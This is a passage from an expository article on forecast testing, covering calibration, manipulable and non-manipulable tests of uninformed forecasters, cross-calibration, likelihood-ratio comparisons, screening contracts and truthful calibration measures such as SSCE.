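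When there are more than two possible outcomes, such as sun, rain and snow, the calculation is harder. Mannor and Stoltz give a method for any finite number of outcomes, but the computation required each day grows exponentially with that number. They also show how to bring the error to zero by forecasting in stages and using a finer list of forecasts in each.

### A record without predictions

The method uses no information about tomorrow. The forecaster in the table would use the same lottery before a cloudless day as before a hurricane. Foster and Hart suggest that "backcasting" would be a better name than forecasting, because the method only keeps the past record calibrated. Foster and Vohra similarly point out that someone who looks back at a calibrated record from a distant date will find that the forecasts agree with what happened, but that this does not guarantee they will agree with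 what happens next.

The forecaster in the table is not honest, because it has no opinion about tomorrow to report. It rolls dice to decide whether to tell the residents 25% or 50%. An expert who watched the barometer might have the same calibration error, and an examiner who looked only at that error could not tell the two forecasters apart.

The forecasts do have some value. In Murphy's split of the Brier score, the method brings reliability close to zero, and resolution is never negative, so the forecaster's score is at worst slightly higher than that of someone who knew from the start how often it would rain and stated that base rate every day. Matching that score is an achievement in a town without records, but it is also the score of the least refined calibrated forecaster.

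An expert can also use a similar technique to improve forecasts that already contain information, which Foster and Hart call "calibeating".

### What happens when the forecast leaks

The guarantee depends on keeping the draw secret until the weather is settled. This is easy with real weather, which does not react to forecasts, but people can react to them. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (Foster and Hart, 2018) considers an event that someone else controls, such as whether a minister resigns. If the minister reads the published forecast and resigns exactly when it is below 50%, the calibration error will be at least 0.5. Drawing the forecast at random does not help, because the minister knows the result of the draw before deciding.

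Foster and Hart get around this by relaxing the check. An ordinary check treats 29.99% and 30.01% as separate forecasts. In their example, a forecaster says 30.01% on 200 days, of which 10 are wet, and 29.99% on 100 days, of which 80 are wet. The calibration error is about 0.33, which is very high. Yet every forecast was close to 30%, and it rained on exactly 30% of the days (90 of 300). A smoothed check pools nearby forecasts, so its error is close to zero.

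Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, use a precise version of this idea. The examiner gives each forecast p a weight w(p) between −1 and 1, and then adds up the weighted errors:

Σ w(p) · (a − p)

The smooth calibration error is the largest total the examiner can reach by choosing the weights, provided that the weights of any two forecasts differ by no more than the forecasts themselves. Weights of −1 for 30.01% and +1 for 29.99% would expose the forecaster in the example, but the rule allows them to differ by only 0.0002.

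Foster and Hart proved that a forecaster can pass a smoothed check without randomizing. Leaked forecasts then make no difference, since the rainmaker could have worked them out anyway. In the minister example, suppose there is a new minister every day, and the forecaster gives a 50.01% chance of resignation on odd days and 49.99% on even days. The ministers stay on odd days and resign on even days, so half of them resign after forecasts that are all close to 50%. The forecaster would still fail an ordinary check, as well as a check with bins that met at 50%. Foster and Hart's general method works against every strategy the other side might use, and it requires a record of only a fixed number of recent days.

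Someone whose response changes gradually with the forecast loses little from the weaker guarantee, but someone who acts on a sharp threshold can lose much more. The grower from the earlier sections, who pays $30 to cover a crop and loses $100 if rain falls on an uncovered one, switches between the two choices at a forecast of 30%. With the 300 forecasts in the example, the grower would cover the crop on the 200 days when it hardly ever rained and leave it uncovered on the 100 days when it usually did, for a total cost of $14,000. Covering the crop every day would cost $9,000.

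Gupta and Ramdas offer another way to stay calibrated without randomising. Their forecaster announces a narrow range, such as 29% to 31%, and the examiner judges the record by whichever end is closer to what happened.

### How long the record has to be

These methods take time to become calibrated. Researchers usually measure the total error, which is the calibration error multiplied by the number of days T. Hart's guarantee of an error of 1/N after N³ days means that the total error grows no faster than T^(2/3). For more than twenty years, nobody knew a method with a better guarantee.

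If the rainmaker tosses a fair coin every day, luck alone produces a total error of about √T, whichever method the forecaster uses. Qiao and Valiant (2020) proved in *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping* that a cleverer rainmaker can force this error up to about T^0.528.

The proof uses a board game between the forecaster and the rainmaker. The squares represent forecasts in order from 0% to 100%. A plus on a square means it has rained too often after that forecast, and a minus means it has rained too rarely. On each turn the rainmaker points to an empty square, and the forecaster has to put a plus or a minus there. The forecaster may also remove any pluses to the right of that square and any minuses to its left.

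The rule for removing signs reflects how a forecaster can repair a record. Suppose the chance of rain today is 40%. If it has rained too often on days forecast at 60%, saying 60% today will probably bring that frequency down. If it has rained too often on days forecast at 20%, saying 20% today would probably make the error worse. The signs left at the end of the game are errors the forecaster could not repair, so the rainmaker tries to leave as many as possible.

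Dagan and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, showed that a slight variant of this game, in which the rainmaker can point again to a square the forecaster has cleared, determines whether anyone can improve on T^(2/3). They then found a forecasting strategy that improves on T^(2/3), but did not calculate by how much. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*, simplified the strategy and obtained an exponent of 0.6629. Both results rely on the minimax theorem and so provide no practical method. Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound*, gave an efficient algorithm, also with an exponent slightly below 2/3.

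Dagan and colleagues also raised the lower limit, to about T^0.544. Even a rainmaker who ignores the forecasts can force progress this slow. The table shows how much longer a record must be, under each exponent, for the guaranteed calibration error to fall to a tenth of its value.

| Total error | What researchers have proved | Days needed to cut the calibration error tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| T^(2/3) | A forecaster can guarantee this (Hart) | 1,000 times as many |
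| T^0.6629 | A forecaster can guarantee this (Dai and Fishelson) | about 930 times as many |
| T^0.544 | No forecaster can guarantee less (Dagan and colleagues) | about 156 times as many |
| T^0.528 | No forecaster can guarantee less (Qiao and Valiant) | about 131 times as many |

A deadline for reaching low calibration error that is strict enough to fail an uninformed forecaster would often fail an informed one too. Hart points out that if the true chance of rain varies evenly between 0% and 100%, a forecaster who knows it and rounds it to N values also needs on the order of N³ days to reach an error of 1/N.

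Examiners also rarely require the error to disappear. If they accept any calibration error below a fixed tolerance, such as 0.05, the uninformed forecaster has an easier task. Gupta and Ramdas show that the expected excess over the tolerance can shrink in proportion to 1/√T, and that no forecaster can guarantee a faster rate in the ordinary game.

For smoothed calibration, Ji and Gu proved in November 2026 that the best possible total error is of order √T. If a coin toss decided the weather, a forecaster could offset bad luck with slightly biased forecasts and keep the total far lower. Ji and Gu's rainmaker makes this harder by making further rain more likely whenever it has rained more than the forecasts implied. The forecaster can then reduce the excess only by giving forecasts that are noticeably too high. If the excess reaches √T/3 anyway, the rainmaker makes it rain every day from then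 on, so the forecaster can never reduce it.

Forecasters can match this rate without randomising. Ji and Gu cite a method for which the total change needed to make the forecasts perfectly calibrated is at most 2√T + 1 over T days. Over 10,000 days that is 201, or an average of about two percentage points per forecast.

### What this means for real forecasters

Real forecasters rarely face questions from someone trying to make them fail, which makes it easier for an uninformed forecaster to pass a calibration check. *Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration* (2026) gives a method whose total calibration error depends on how often the chance of rain changes. If the chance changes only J − 1 times over T forecasts, the error grows roughly like √(JT). If it never changes, the error grows at about the rate that luck alone would produce. The forecaster does not need to know in advance how often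 the chance will change.

Foster and Hart note that their method also works on any series of unrelated yes-or-no questions. They suggest that this may help to explain why good calibration is so common among well-known forecasters. FiveThirtyEight, an American website that forecast elections and sport, had given a 10% chance to 107,962 outcomes by June 2019, and 9% of them happened. Foster and Hart argue that calibration is so easy to achieve that it should surprise nobody, but they do not accuse such forecasters of deliberately balancing their errors. They propose checking whether new errors tend to offset old ones.

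How much evidence a passed calibration check provides therefore depends on whether the forecasters were trying to pass it. Tetlock's pundits show that people who make no effort to be calibrated can fail badly, so among people like them a good record is some evidence of judgement. But when forecasters know their calibration will be checked and have something to gain from passing, the uninformed ones can pass about as often as the informed ones, so a pass is almost worthless as evidence.

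The method needs regular feedback to work. A forecaster who has to submit 100 forecasts on January 1 for events later in the year cannot use early results to adjust later forecasts. No other method can guarantee calibration in this case either, because the forecasts would have to be close to 100% if all the events happened and close to 0% if none did. An examiner can therefore rule out this kind of error correction by collecting all the forecasts before any results arrive, though a forecaster could still pass by guessing the base rate from similar past questions.

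A more demanding test than calibration may not solve the problem. Foster and Vohra explain that Alvaro Sandroni used a similar minimax argument to prove that uninformed forecasters can also pass a wide range of other tests.

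## Stronger tests and comparison between forecasters

In the alternating weather, an examiner could expose the forecaster who always says 50% by checking the odd days separately, because it rains on all of them. Since the late 1990s, researchers have asked whether a more demanding test could fail uninformed forecasters but pass informed ones. If the examiner has only one forecaster's daily forecasts and the outcomes, the answer is almost always no.

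### Checking chosen days

In *Any Inspection is Manipulable*, Lehrer (2001) studied tests that check forecasts only on certain days. A checking rule determines each morning, from the weather so far, whether the day counts. It might select odd-numbered days, or days that follow two wet ones. The forecaster passes if the average forecast on the selected days approaches the frequency of rain on them. Dawid's theorem implies that an informed forecaster will pass. Lehrer proved that an uninformed forecaster who knows the rules can pass all of them at once, whatever the weather, even if the list of rules is infinite.

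For each rule that applies today, a rain forecaster using this method takes the average error so far (the frequency of rain minus the average forecast) and divides it by the number of days the rule has selected, including today. The forecaster adds up the results and forecasts 100% if the total is positive and 0% if it is negative.

Suppose one rule selects every day and another selects only days after a wet day. Over 20 days, it rained 5 percentage points more often than the forecaster said. On the 10 of those days that followed a wet day, it rained 10 points less often than the forecaster said. If yesterday was wet, both rules select today. Dividing each rule's average error by its number of days, including today, and adding the results gives 0.05/21 − 0.10/11, or about −0.007. Because this total is negative, the forecaster says 0%. If it stays dry, there is no new error. If it rains, the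 error makes the first record worse but improves the second, which has the larger term in the total.

An ordinary calibration check would expose these absurd forecasts, since it would often rain after a forecast of 0%. Lehrer's rules miss the problem because they select each day without using that day's forecast. In 2003, Alvaro Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Rakesh Vohra studied a test that selects days by a list of rules and then groups the selected days by forecast. An uninformed forecaster can pass this test too, but only by randomising.

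The stricter checks do improve the forecasts. To pass separate checks on odd and even days in the alternating weather, a forecaster must eventually forecast nearly 100% on odd days and nearly 0% on even days, which is what residents need. But the idea of separating odd days from even ones came from the examiner. Passing shows only that the forecaster has picked up the patterns the examiner tests for, which the examiner could have found in the weather records.

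### Any test that informed forecasters pass

A test is manipulable if an uninformed forecaster can pass it with high probability whatever happens. *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) restates Sandroni's 2003 theorem on manipulable tests. The theorem covers any test that ends after a fixed number of days and uses only the daily forecasts and the weather. If an informed forecaster would pass such a test with at least 95% probability, whatever process generates the weather, then an uninformed forecaster can pass it with a probability as close to 95% as they like, whatever the weather.

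A forecaster who knew the process could pass 95% of the time by reporting its probabilities. As in Hart's minimax proof, it follows that some random choice among forecasting plans passes almost as often without that knowledge. Any fixed sequence of wet and dry days counts as a process, so the guarantee covers every possible sequence.

*Testable Forecasts* (Pomatto, 2019) gives an example with a simple lottery. The examiner compares the forecaster with a fair coin over, say, ten days. The coin gives each of the 1,024 possible sequences of wet and dry days a probability of 1/1,024. The forecaster's probability for a sequence is the product of the probabilities they gave to each day's weather, and they pass if the actual sequence was more likely under their forecasts than under the coin. An uninformed forecaster can pick one sequence at random, treat it as impossible, and give each of the others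 a probability of 1/1,023. They fail only if the weather follows the sequence they ruled out, and the chance of that is 1/1,024 whatever the weather does. An informed forecaster would do worse if the weather really were a coin toss, because their forecasts would match the coin's and a tie is not enough to pass.

Another kind of test uses bets. In Vovk and Shafer (2005), *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, a sceptic starts with $1 and bets against the forecaster without going into debt. The forecaster fails if the sceptic's wealth grows without limit. A forecast of 30% means the sceptic can buy or sell, for 30 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. If it rains on half of the days forecast at 30%, a sceptic who keeps buying tickets on those days will get rich. The sceptic can also profit from faults that a calibration check misses, such as observed frequencies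 that converge more slowly than chance allows.

Vovk and Shafer proved that a forecaster who randomises can stop this from happening if the sceptic says in advance how they would bet on each possible forecast. Suppose the sceptic will buy one ticket if the forecast is below 50% and sell one if it is above. The forecaster tosses a coin to choose between forecasts of 49.9% and 50.1%. Whether it rains or stays dry, the sceptic is equally likely to gain 50.1 cents or lose 49.9 cents. The sceptic's expected gain is a tenth of a cent, and the forecaster can make it smaller by choosing forecasts that are closer together. The result holds whether or not a random process generates the weather.

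Shmaya (2008), in *Many inspections are manipulable*, proved that even an endless record would not expose an uninformed forecaster. His theorem covers every Borel test of the daily forecasts and the weather, a class that includes any test built from statements about finitely many days using ordinary logic and limits. Exceptions exist outside this class, but Shmaya needed the axiom of choice to construct one. His proof, unlike Lehrer's, does not show how to produce the forecasts.

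These theorems assume a test that an informed forecaster is likely to pass, whatever the true process is. They also assume that the examiner sees only the forecasts made as the actual weather unfolded. If Monday was wet, the examiner sees the forecast for Tuesday but never learns what it would have been after a dry Monday.

### Asking for a full theory in advance

An examiner can drop the second assumption by asking the forecaster, before the first day, for the chance of rain after every possible history. Dekel and Feinberg (2004) showed in *A True Expert Knows which Question Should be Asked* that this makes a good test possible. The forecaster names a "small" set of weather sequences that should contain the actual one. For example, a forecaster who knows that each day has an independent 2/3 chance of rain can name the sequences in which it rains on 2/3 of days in the long run. This set has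 probability one if the forecaster is right and zero under most other processes.

"Small" has a topological meaning here. A set of weather records is small if it is made up of a list of sets, each of which can be ruled out by some continuation of the record, however the record begins. Dekel and Feinberg proved that an informed forecaster can always name a small set that has probability one. An uninformed forecaster who names any small set will fail with certainty, except under a collection of processes that is itself small.

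*A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) gives explicit instructions for the examiner. The examiner first lists infinitely many weather sequences, such as all those that stay dry from some day on. Around each one, the examiner draws a zone containing every sequence that matches it for a certain number of days from the start. The examiner makes the zones narrow enough that the forecaster's theory gives them a tiny total probability. In a simplified version, suppose the theory is that each day's weather is like a fair coin toss. The forecaster fails if the weather matches the first listed sequence for 11 days, the second for 12, the third for 13, or any later one under the same pattern. If the theory is right, the chance of failing is at most 1/1,024.

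An uninformed forecaster cannot pass the test by choosing a theory at random. Each theory has a zone around every listed sequence. If the weather follows one of these sequences for long enough, it enters the zones of nearly all the theories the forecaster might have drawn.

The examiner may have to wait a very long time for this to happen. *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) proves that an uninformed forecaster can postpone failure for any number of days chosen in advance. This holds for every test that informed forecasters are likely to pass, including tests of full theories. If the examiner has to stop on a fixed day, the test is finite, and the minimax argument applies again.

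A topologically small set can still have high probability. If a fair coin decides the weather, the long-run frequency of rain will be 50% with probability one, yet the sequences with that frequency form a small set. Sandroni and Shmaya point out that most classes of processes that modellers use are also small in this sense, and that the topological results do not establish how likely a test is to catch an uninformed forecaster. Olszewski and Sandroni do not claim that an uninformed forecaster is likely to fail their test. They proved that, for any finite list of processes, an uninformed forecaster has a strategy that passes almost as often as an informed forecaster would, whichever process on the list is the true one.

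A full theory is also a lot to ask of a forecaster. Even a ten-day theory consists of 1,023 probabilities. A meteorologist who looks at new satellite images every morning could not write down in advance how they would respond to all of them.

Keeping the test secret is less demanding, but it does not solve the problem. If the examiner chooses among tests at random and the forecaster knows the odds, the forecaster can still find a randomized strategy that is likely to pass whichever test the examiner draws. But no single randomized strategy passes every test, so an examiner who could predict the forecaster's strategy would gain an advantage.

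### Restricting the possible processes

The other assumption an examiner can drop is the first. Suppose everyone agrees that each day has the same chance of rain, independent of other days, but only an informed forecaster knows that chance. The forecaster has to name one number and keep to it. The examiner can then compare it with the observed frequency, and a forecaster who guessed will probably be wrong.

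Pomatto turns this into a likelihood test, in which the benchmark is an imaginary forecaster who starts unsure of the chance of rain and updates as the record grows. A forecaster passes if the actual weather was more likely under their number than under the benchmark's forecasts. Suppose the benchmark starts by treating every chance from 0% to 100% as equally plausible, and it rains on 70 of 100 days. The weather was then about nine times as likely under a forecast of 70% as under the benchmark, so a forecaster who said 70% passes. A forecaster who said 50% fails, because the weather was more than 400 times as likely under the benchmark. Every whole percentage from 60% to 78% passes, so a forecaster who picked one at random would have had about a one in five chance of passing. If it rained on 7,000 of 10,000 days, only numbers within about 1.4 percentage points of 70% would pass.

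Pomatto proved that a similar test exists for some classes of processes and not for others. Whether one exists depends on the forecasts of someone who is unsure which process in the class is true and averages over the possibilities. If some such average is easy to tell apart from every process in the class, given enough data, the examiner can use it as the benchmark. In the example, the benchmark changes its forecast as evidence arrives, while a forecaster who knows the chance of rain always gives the same forecast. The same approach works for processes in which tomorrow's weather depends only on today's.

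If the average belongs to the class, an uninformed forecaster can report it. This holds for exchangeable processes, in which the probability of a sequence depends on how many wet days it contains and not on their order. An exchangeable process is like a coin whose bias was drawn at random, so the class includes forecasters who are unsure about the bias and learn as they go. Sandroni and Shmaya show that every finite test of daily forecasts for this class is manipulable if informed forecasters are likely to pass it. They also found a test that uses an endless record and is not manipulable, because a tester can eventually learn the bias from the weather and the forecaster's initial probability for each bias from the forecasts.

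Restricting the class means that an informed forecaster fails if the truth lies outside it. If the examiner assumes a constant chance of rain, a forecaster who knows that the climate is getting drier cannot offer an acceptable theory. A larger class reduces this risk. Olszewski and Sandroni describe a finite test that allows every theory except those whose forecasts are too close to 50% too often. The trick of ruling out one sequence in 1,024 fails here because it produces forecasts of almost exactly 50% on most days. But Pomatto points out that non-manipulability is a weaker guarantee when the class is larger. It ensures only that, for each lottery, the forecaster would probably fail under some process in the class, and that process may be far-fetched.

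An examiner can also exploit the forecaster's limited computing power. Olszewski and Sandroni cite a test by Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra that uses only daily forecasts and takes a lot of computation to manipulate. A lottery that passes the test exists, so the test protects only against uninformed forecasters who lack the computing power to carry out that lottery.

### Cross-calibration

When two forecasters predict the same events, an examiner can use each one's forecasts to help test the other. Feinberg and Stewart (2008) do this in *Testing Multiple Forecasters* with a test they call cross-calibration. The examiner groups the days by the pair of forecasts, so that all days on which one forecaster said 40% and the other said 30% go together. A forecaster passes if the observed frequency in every group matches their own forecast. (In the formal version, forecasts are narrow ranges, and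 only pairs that keep recurring count.) The frequency on the 40%/30% days cannot match both forecasts, so if such days keep recurring, at least one forecaster will fail.

Suppose it rains on 50 of 100 days. Ann forecasts a 50% chance of rain every day. Ben forecasts 80% on half the days and 20% on the rest. It rains on 40 of Ben's 80% days and 10 of his 20% days, so both forecasters have a calibration error of zero. But if we group the days by both forecasts, the frequency of rain in each group matches Ben's forecast and not Ann's.

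| Ann says | Ben says | Days | Wet days | Observed frequency | Ann's gap | Ben's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 0.30 | 0 |
| 50% | 20% | 50 | 10 | 20% | 0.30 | 0 |

Ann fails and Ben passes. The examiner does not need to know anything about the weather or guess which days to check, because Ben's forecasts sort the days into groups. If Ben had chosen between 80% and 20% by flipping a coin, it would have rained on about half the days in each group, and he would have failed instead of Ann.

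Feinberg and Stewart proved that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities is certain to pass in the long run, whatever the rivals do. The rivals announce their forecasts before the weather occurs, so sorting days by those forecasts cannot reveal a pattern that the true probabilities don't already account for. When an uninformed forecaster is tested alongside an informed one, the uninformed one can pass only if their forecasts stay close to the true probabilities from some day on. Whatever method they use, the probability of this is zero except under a topologically small set of processes, and the earlier reservations about "small" apply here too.

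However, the test can fail forecasters who deserve some trust. Ann may have been honest if she knew only how often it rains. Two honest and informative forecasters can also both fail. Suppose it rains on 90% of days when the barometer is low and the wind is from the west, on 50% of days when only one of these is true, and on 10% when neither is. All four combinations are equally common. One forecaster watches only the barometer and says 70% when it is low and 30% otherwise. The other watches only the wind and says 70% when it is from the west and 30% otherwise. Each is calibrated when tested alone. But on days when both say 70%, it rains 90% of the time, so both fail. Failing cross-calibration shows only that the forecaster was missing information that the rival's forecasts contained.

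Cross-calibration also requires a long record. With ten possible forecasts each, two forecasters can produce 100 pairs and three can produce 1,000 combinations, so many combinations will occur only a few times and luck will affect their results more. The forecasters must also announce their forecasts at the same time, or an uninformed one could copy an informed one.

The test is weaker when neither forecaster is informed. If Ben also said 50% every day, all the days would fall into one group, and both forecasters would pass. An uninformed forecaster who knows what methods the rivals use can choose a method that passes whatever the weather. Feinberg and Stewart proved that, under a slightly stricter version of the test, two uninformed forecasters cannot both pass except on a topologically small set of weather sequences. The result assumes that they randomize independently, since forecasters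 who use the same random draws can act as one. The stricter version can also fail an informed forecaster when the true chance of rain is very close to the boundary between two ranges.

### Likelihood ratios

A simpler test compares the probabilities that two forecasters gave to what happened. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein proposed such a test in 2008. For each forecaster, the examiner multiplies together the probabilities given to each day's observed weather, and then prefers the forecaster with the larger product. The ratio of the two products is the likelihood ratio.

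In the example, Ben gave what happened a probability of 80% on 80 of the 100 days and 20% on the other 20. Ann always gave 50%. Each of the 80 days multiplies the ratio of Ben's likelihood to Ann's by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each of the other 20 multiplies it by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. After ten days in the same proportions, eight of the first kind and two of the second, the weather is 1.6⁸ · 0.4² ≈ 7 times as likely under Ben's forecasts as under Ann's. After all 100 days, it is more than 200 million times as likely.

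Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019), in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, turn the ratio into a score between 0 and 1. If f and g are the probabilities that the two forecasters gave to the whole record, the first forecaster's score is

f / (f + g)

and the second forecaster gets the rest. After the ten days, Ben's score is about 0.87. Kavaler and Smorodinsky show that this is essentially the only method that meets three requirements. It must ignore the forecasters' names. Each forecaster, trusting their own probabilities, must think it unlikely that the method will strongly favour the other. And if a forecaster thinks an event is much more likely than the rival does, there must be some chance that the event happens and the method favours that forecaster.

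In the alternating weather, the timid forecaster says 75% before rain and 25% before a dry day. This forecaster and one who always says 50% would both fail a cross-calibration test, but here too the likelihood ratio sensibly favors the timid one. After ten days, the weather is 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58 times as likely under the timid forecasts as under the constant 50%.

The comparison is also quick when the forecasts differ enough. Al-Najjar and Weinstein showed that an uninformed forecaster is unlikely to beat an informed one unless the uninformed forecaster's predictions are close to the truth in all but a fixed number of periods. That number does not depend on the uninformed forecaster's method. Feinberg and Stewart give no such fixed limit for cross-calibration.

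However, a likelihood ratio only ranks the forecasters. Kavaler and Smorodinsky imagine that a fair coin decides the weather while one forecaster always says 60% and the other always says 10%. Both are wrong, but 60% is closer to the true probability. If it rains on five of ten days, the first forecaster's score is above 0.99. An examiner who took this score as a sign of expertise would be mistaken, since always saying 50% would be more accurate. The ranking also can't reveal that all the forecasters are uninformed and choosing their forecasts strategically, because one of them will still rank first or they will tie.

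### Contracts that only informed forecasters accept

An examiner might also try to make uninformed forecasters turn down the job. Olszewski and Sandroni suggest paying the forecaster in advance and charging a larger penalty if they fail the test. Suppose the payment is $100, the penalty is $1,000 and an informed forecaster has a 1% chance of failing. The informed forecaster expects to gain $90 and accepts. If the test is manipulable, an uninformed forecaster can expect to gain about the same and accepts too.

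If the test is not manipulable, then for every lottery the uninformed forecaster might use, some weather would almost certainly make them fail and lose $900. A forecaster who judges the offer by its worst case will refuse it. But Olszewski and Sandroni acknowledge that a less pessimistic forecaster might consider such weather unlikely and accept, so the test deters only uninformed forecasters who are cautious enough.

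In *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026) define an expert as someone who can find out more before reporting, even if they don't know the right probabilities at the start. A "charlatan" cannot find out more. They cite evidence from geopolitical forecasting tournaments, where people who revised their forecasts more often also looked up more information and became more accurate over time.

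They first prove that without this ability to learn, any contract that pays according to which of finitely many outcomes occurs and attracts every expert also attracts every charlatan. This is because a charlatan can hold any belief that an expert can hold, and terms that attract every expert must be good enough under every possible belief.

Learning changes this. Suppose there are two theories about a new treatment, one giving a clinical trial a 75% chance of success and the other a 25% chance. A specialist can run a small pilot study that points to the right theory 75% of the time. The contract pays an adviser $380. The adviser then names the result they consider less likely, success or failure, and pays $800 if it occurs.

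A charlatan who thinks the two theories are equally likely has a 50% chance of paying the penalty, so they expect to lose $20 and refuse. A specialist with the same belief can run the pilot study for $40 and name the result that the study makes less likely. This reduces the chance of paying the penalty to 37.5%, so the specialist expects to gain $380 − $300 − $40 = $40. A specialist who is more than 55% sure of one theory expects to gain without a pilot study, so every specialist has a reason to accept.

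To set these amounts, the examiner has to know roughly how much the pilot study costs and how much it helps. The calculation also assumes that advisers care only about their average gain. Even then, the contract deters only some charlatans. One who is more than 55% sure of either theory expects to gain and will accept, even if the belief has no basis. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that any contract that deters all charlatans, whatever they believe, also deters the experts, because an expert who has finished learning still holds a belief that some charlatan could hold.

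## When reporting the truth makes the record look worse

A calibration check can also mislead when the forecaster knows the true probabilities. Observed frequencies differ by chance from even the best forecasts. A forecaster whose pay or ranking depends on calibration error can offset these chance differences by reporting probabilities they don't believe.

### Offsetting a coin toss

*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) describes an example that can be restated as weather in three-day blocks. In each block, a fair coin toss decides whether it rains on the first day, the second day is always dry, and the third is always wet. The forecaster knows all this.

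An honest forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%. The forecasts of 0% and 100% are always right, so all the calibration error comes from the 50% days, which are coin tosses. In 300 days there are 100 tosses, and the number of wet days among them differs from 50 by about 4 on average. The total error (the calibration error multiplied by the number of days) is therefore about 4, and it grows in proportion to √T, where T is the number of days.

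The forecaster can remove this error with one false forecast per block.

| Weather on the first day | Forecast for first day | Forecast for second day (always dry) | Forecast for third day (always wet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| No rain | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Every block now has two days with a forecast of 50%, one wet and one dry. The forecasts of 0% and 100% are still always right, so the calibration error is exactly zero at the end of every block, however the coin lands. Uninformed forecasters repair their records in a similar way, but this forecaster has to tell residents "50%" in every block about a day whose weather it knows for certain. Its Brier score doubles, from 0.083 to 0.167.

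The honest forecaster's calibration error is still small, at about 0.013 after 300 days, and approaches zero as the record grows. An examiner who accepts any error below 0.05 would probably pass both forecasters. The false forecasts have an advantage when forecasters compete for the lowest error or a developer adjusts a model to minimise it.

The forecaster can do this even when no day's outcome is certain. Haghtalab and colleagues prove a similar result for smooth calibration error, which pools nearby forecasts, whenever the days are independent and their chances of rain stay away from 0% and 100%. Over T days, an honest forecaster's total error is of order √T, while a strategic forecaster can keep theirs to a power of log T, which is far lower in a long record.

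### True probabilities that never repeat

The gap can be much larger, even if the forecaster submits every forecast before seeing any results. In *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) consider true probabilities spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, with no two the same. If an honest forecaster reports them, each forecast is in its own group, where the observed frequency is either 0% or 100%. Every forecast therefore differs from its observed frequency by at least 1/3, and so the expected calibration error (ECE), calculated without bins, is also at least 1/3. It averages about 0.48, and a longer record does not reduce it.

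A forecaster who says 50% every time has an ECE of order 1/√T, or about 0.04 over 100 days. One who always says 55% is miscalibrated, but their ECE approaches 0.05, about a tenth of the honest forecaster's.

Grouping forecasts into bins reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. With ten equal bins and 100 days, the honest forecaster's ECE would be about 0.08, still twice that of the constant 50%. The honest forecasts fall into four bins, and errors in opposite directions cancel only within a bin. A constant forecast puts every day in the same bin, so as many errors as possible cancel. Hartline and colleagues prove that replacing every forecast with the average forecast never raises the calibration error, whatever the outcomes. The result covers ECE with or without bins, smooth calibration error, and the distance from calibration, which is how far the forecasts would have to move to become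 calibrated.

### Completeness, soundness and truthfulness

Haghtalab and colleagues say that a measure of calibration error should be complete and sound. A complete measure gives accurate forecasts a low error. Perfect foresight must score zero, and if every day has the same chance of rain, the average error of a forecaster who always states that chance must approach zero as the record grows. A sound measure gives wrong forecasts a high error. If the forecaster always states some other chance, or is certain and wrong every day, the average error must not approach zero.

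A measure is truthful if a forecaster who knows the probabilities gets the lowest expected error by reporting them. Truthfulness alone doesn't make a measure useful, since a measure that gave every forecaster zero would be truthful. The Brier score is truthful but not complete, meaning that an honest forecaster's average error need not approach zero as the record grows. For fair coin tosses, it stays at 0.25.

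A truthfulness gap exists when the honest forecaster's expected error is higher than the lowest any strategy could achieve. The table lists the gaps that Haghtalab and colleagues found, in total error over T days. Two of the error measures are based on the regret of users who take the forecasts at face value. Swap regret compares such a user with the best rule for choosing an action from each forecast, and U-calibration compares them with someone who takes the same action every day. Both measures count only the user with the most regret.

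| Measure | Complete | Sound | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, maximum swap regret | Yes | Yes | No: honesty can cost order T when another strategy costs 0 |
| Smooth calibration, distance from calibration, interval calibration, Laplace-kernel calibration | Yes | Yes | No: honesty can cost order √T when another strategy costs 0 |
| U-calibration | Yes | Yes | No: honesty can cost order √T when another strategy's cost stays bounded |
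| Strictly proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score | No | Yes | Yes |
| Subsampled smooth calibration error (SSCE) | Yes | Yes | Up to a constant factor |

These versions of completeness and soundness mostly test forecasters who give the same forecast every day. Hartline and colleagues set a stricter standard, which requires the expected error to approach zero for every calibrated forecaster and for no miscalibrated one. ECE without bins is not complete by this standard, because the honest forecaster in their example is calibrated and still scores at least 1/3.

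### Scoring a random selection of days

The misreporting forecaster in the block example reaches zero by pairing each coin toss with a day that had the opposite weather. The pair balances only if both days count. Haghtalab and colleagues therefore designed SSCE, which uses random selections of days. It averages the smooth calibration error, with the same limits on the examiner's weights w(p) as before, over every possible selection S of the days:

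SSCE = average over S of [ max over w of Σ w(p) · (a − p), summed over the days in S ]

Averaging over all selections is the same as tossing a coin for each day to decide whether it counts. In half of the blocks, only one day of the pair counts, so the other day's error can't cancel its error. Over 300 days, the honest and misreporting forecasters both have an expected SSCE of about 2.8, so misreporting no longer improves the score.

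Haghtalab and colleagues prove that an honest forecaster's expected SSCE is at most a constant multiple of the lowest any strategy could achieve, even when each day's weather depends on earlier days. Whatever the forecaster reports, some outcomes will be at least 50 percentage points away from the forecast. If there are N such days, selecting days at random leaves an error of order √N that no choice of forecasts can cancel. The constant is the same for every record length, but the theorem does not guarantee that it is close to 1, so lying may still reduce the error by a fixed proportion.

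A low SSCE does not mean that a forecaster is informed either. Haghtalab and colleagues show that a forecaster who knows nothing can keep SSCE to order √T against any rainmaker, without randomising. An expert who honestly reports the probabilities of coin tosses has an SSCE of the same order.

### Measures that protect users

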